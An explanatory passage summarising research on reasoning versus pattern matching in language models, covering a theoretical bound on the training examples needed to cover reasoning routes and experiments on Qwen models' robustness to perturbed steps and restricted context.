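Some researchers think reasoning versus pattern matching is a false choice. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning is a graded ability in both people and models, and that content always influences it somewhat. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, make this view more precise by focusing on how much of the earlier text a model needs to predict the next token.

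When someone solving an equation reaches $2x=20$, the next step depends only on that line. Nadgir and colleagues call such a line a state. If a model's training examples contain frequent states, each prediction depends on a small amount of recent text, and the model can learn to work step by step. Without states, each prediction may depend on all the preceding text, and the model has to compare the whole text with patterns from its training.

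On this view, step-by-step reasoning consists of many small acts of pattern matching. Suppose a type of problem has ten stages, each with three possible states, and any state can lead to any state at the next stage. There are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, routes through the stages, but only $9\times 9=81$ steps between neighbouring stages. A model that has learned the 81 steps can follow any of the routes, including thousands it has never seen.

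Nadgir and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the training examples are routes drawn at random, and $|E|$ is the number of different steps, then the expected number of examples needed to cover a share $1-\epsilon$ of all the routes is at most

$$\frac{|E|}{\epsilon}$$

A route counts as covered if each of its steps appears in at least one example. In the problem above, covering 95% of the routes would take at most $81/0.05=1{,}620$ examples. In experiments with artificial data, small transformers learned more than 95% of the routes after training on as few as one in 100 billion of them.

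#### Better reasoning can be more fragile

The researchers then fine-tuned several copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B (2024) to solve equations. Some copies learned to write down the current equation after every operation, some less often and some never. Writing down the equation more often led to higher accuracy. The copies that never wrote it down were no more accurate than a copy that gave its answer without any working.

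To test how easily they could disturb the models, the researchers sometimes replaced a model's next operation with a random one, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it later. When each operation had a 20% chance of being replaced, the copy that wrote a state every time solved 333 problems, and the copy that never wrote one solved 473. At 30%, they solved 190 and 428.

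The model that worked more methodically was easier to disturb, which is the opposite of what the first premise would lead us to expect. It relied on its written steps, so a mistake in one affected all the later ones. The other copy may have made little use of its own steps. But the researchers interfered with the models' steps rather than the wording of the questions, so the result doesn't show that better reasoners are more sensitive to rewording.

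#### What this view predicts about rewording

If reasoning is a matter of degree, consistency should be too, and it should depend on how a model works through a problem as well as on which model it is. A model that first restates the problem in a standard form, such as "A is lighter than B", should give the same answer to every wording it restates correctly. An error in the restatement should carry through to the answer. Testers could check this by comparing a model's restatements of different wordings and seeing whether its inconsistent answers come from errors in them.

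Another experiment suggests that a model may have to learn the same structure again in each new form. Nadgir and colleagues replaced the symbols in their artificial data according to a fixed code that changed from one part of the sequence to the next. The number of examples a transformer needed grew with the number of different steps in the coded version, even though the underlying structure was the same. A transformer that discovered that structure would have needed no more examples than before. A pretrained model has an advantage over these small transformers, because it has already learned from ordinary text how expressions such as "fit into" and "contain" are related.

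Larger models also seem to rely largely on recent text. The researchers restricted Qwen3 14B and 32B (both 2025) to the question and the latest part of their own working, a span less than a tenth as long as their average working. The models kept at least 90% of their usual accuracy on school mathematics problems, 80% on competition mathematics and 65% on difficult science questions. However, the question remained available at every step, so its wording could still influence all of their working.

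The theory is also less informative about everyday questions than about equations. Deciding whether to drive to the car wash takes only one or two steps once you notice that the car has to be there. The models that answered "walk" went wrong because they didn't use that fact, and learning to combine many small steps would not necessarily lead them to use it.
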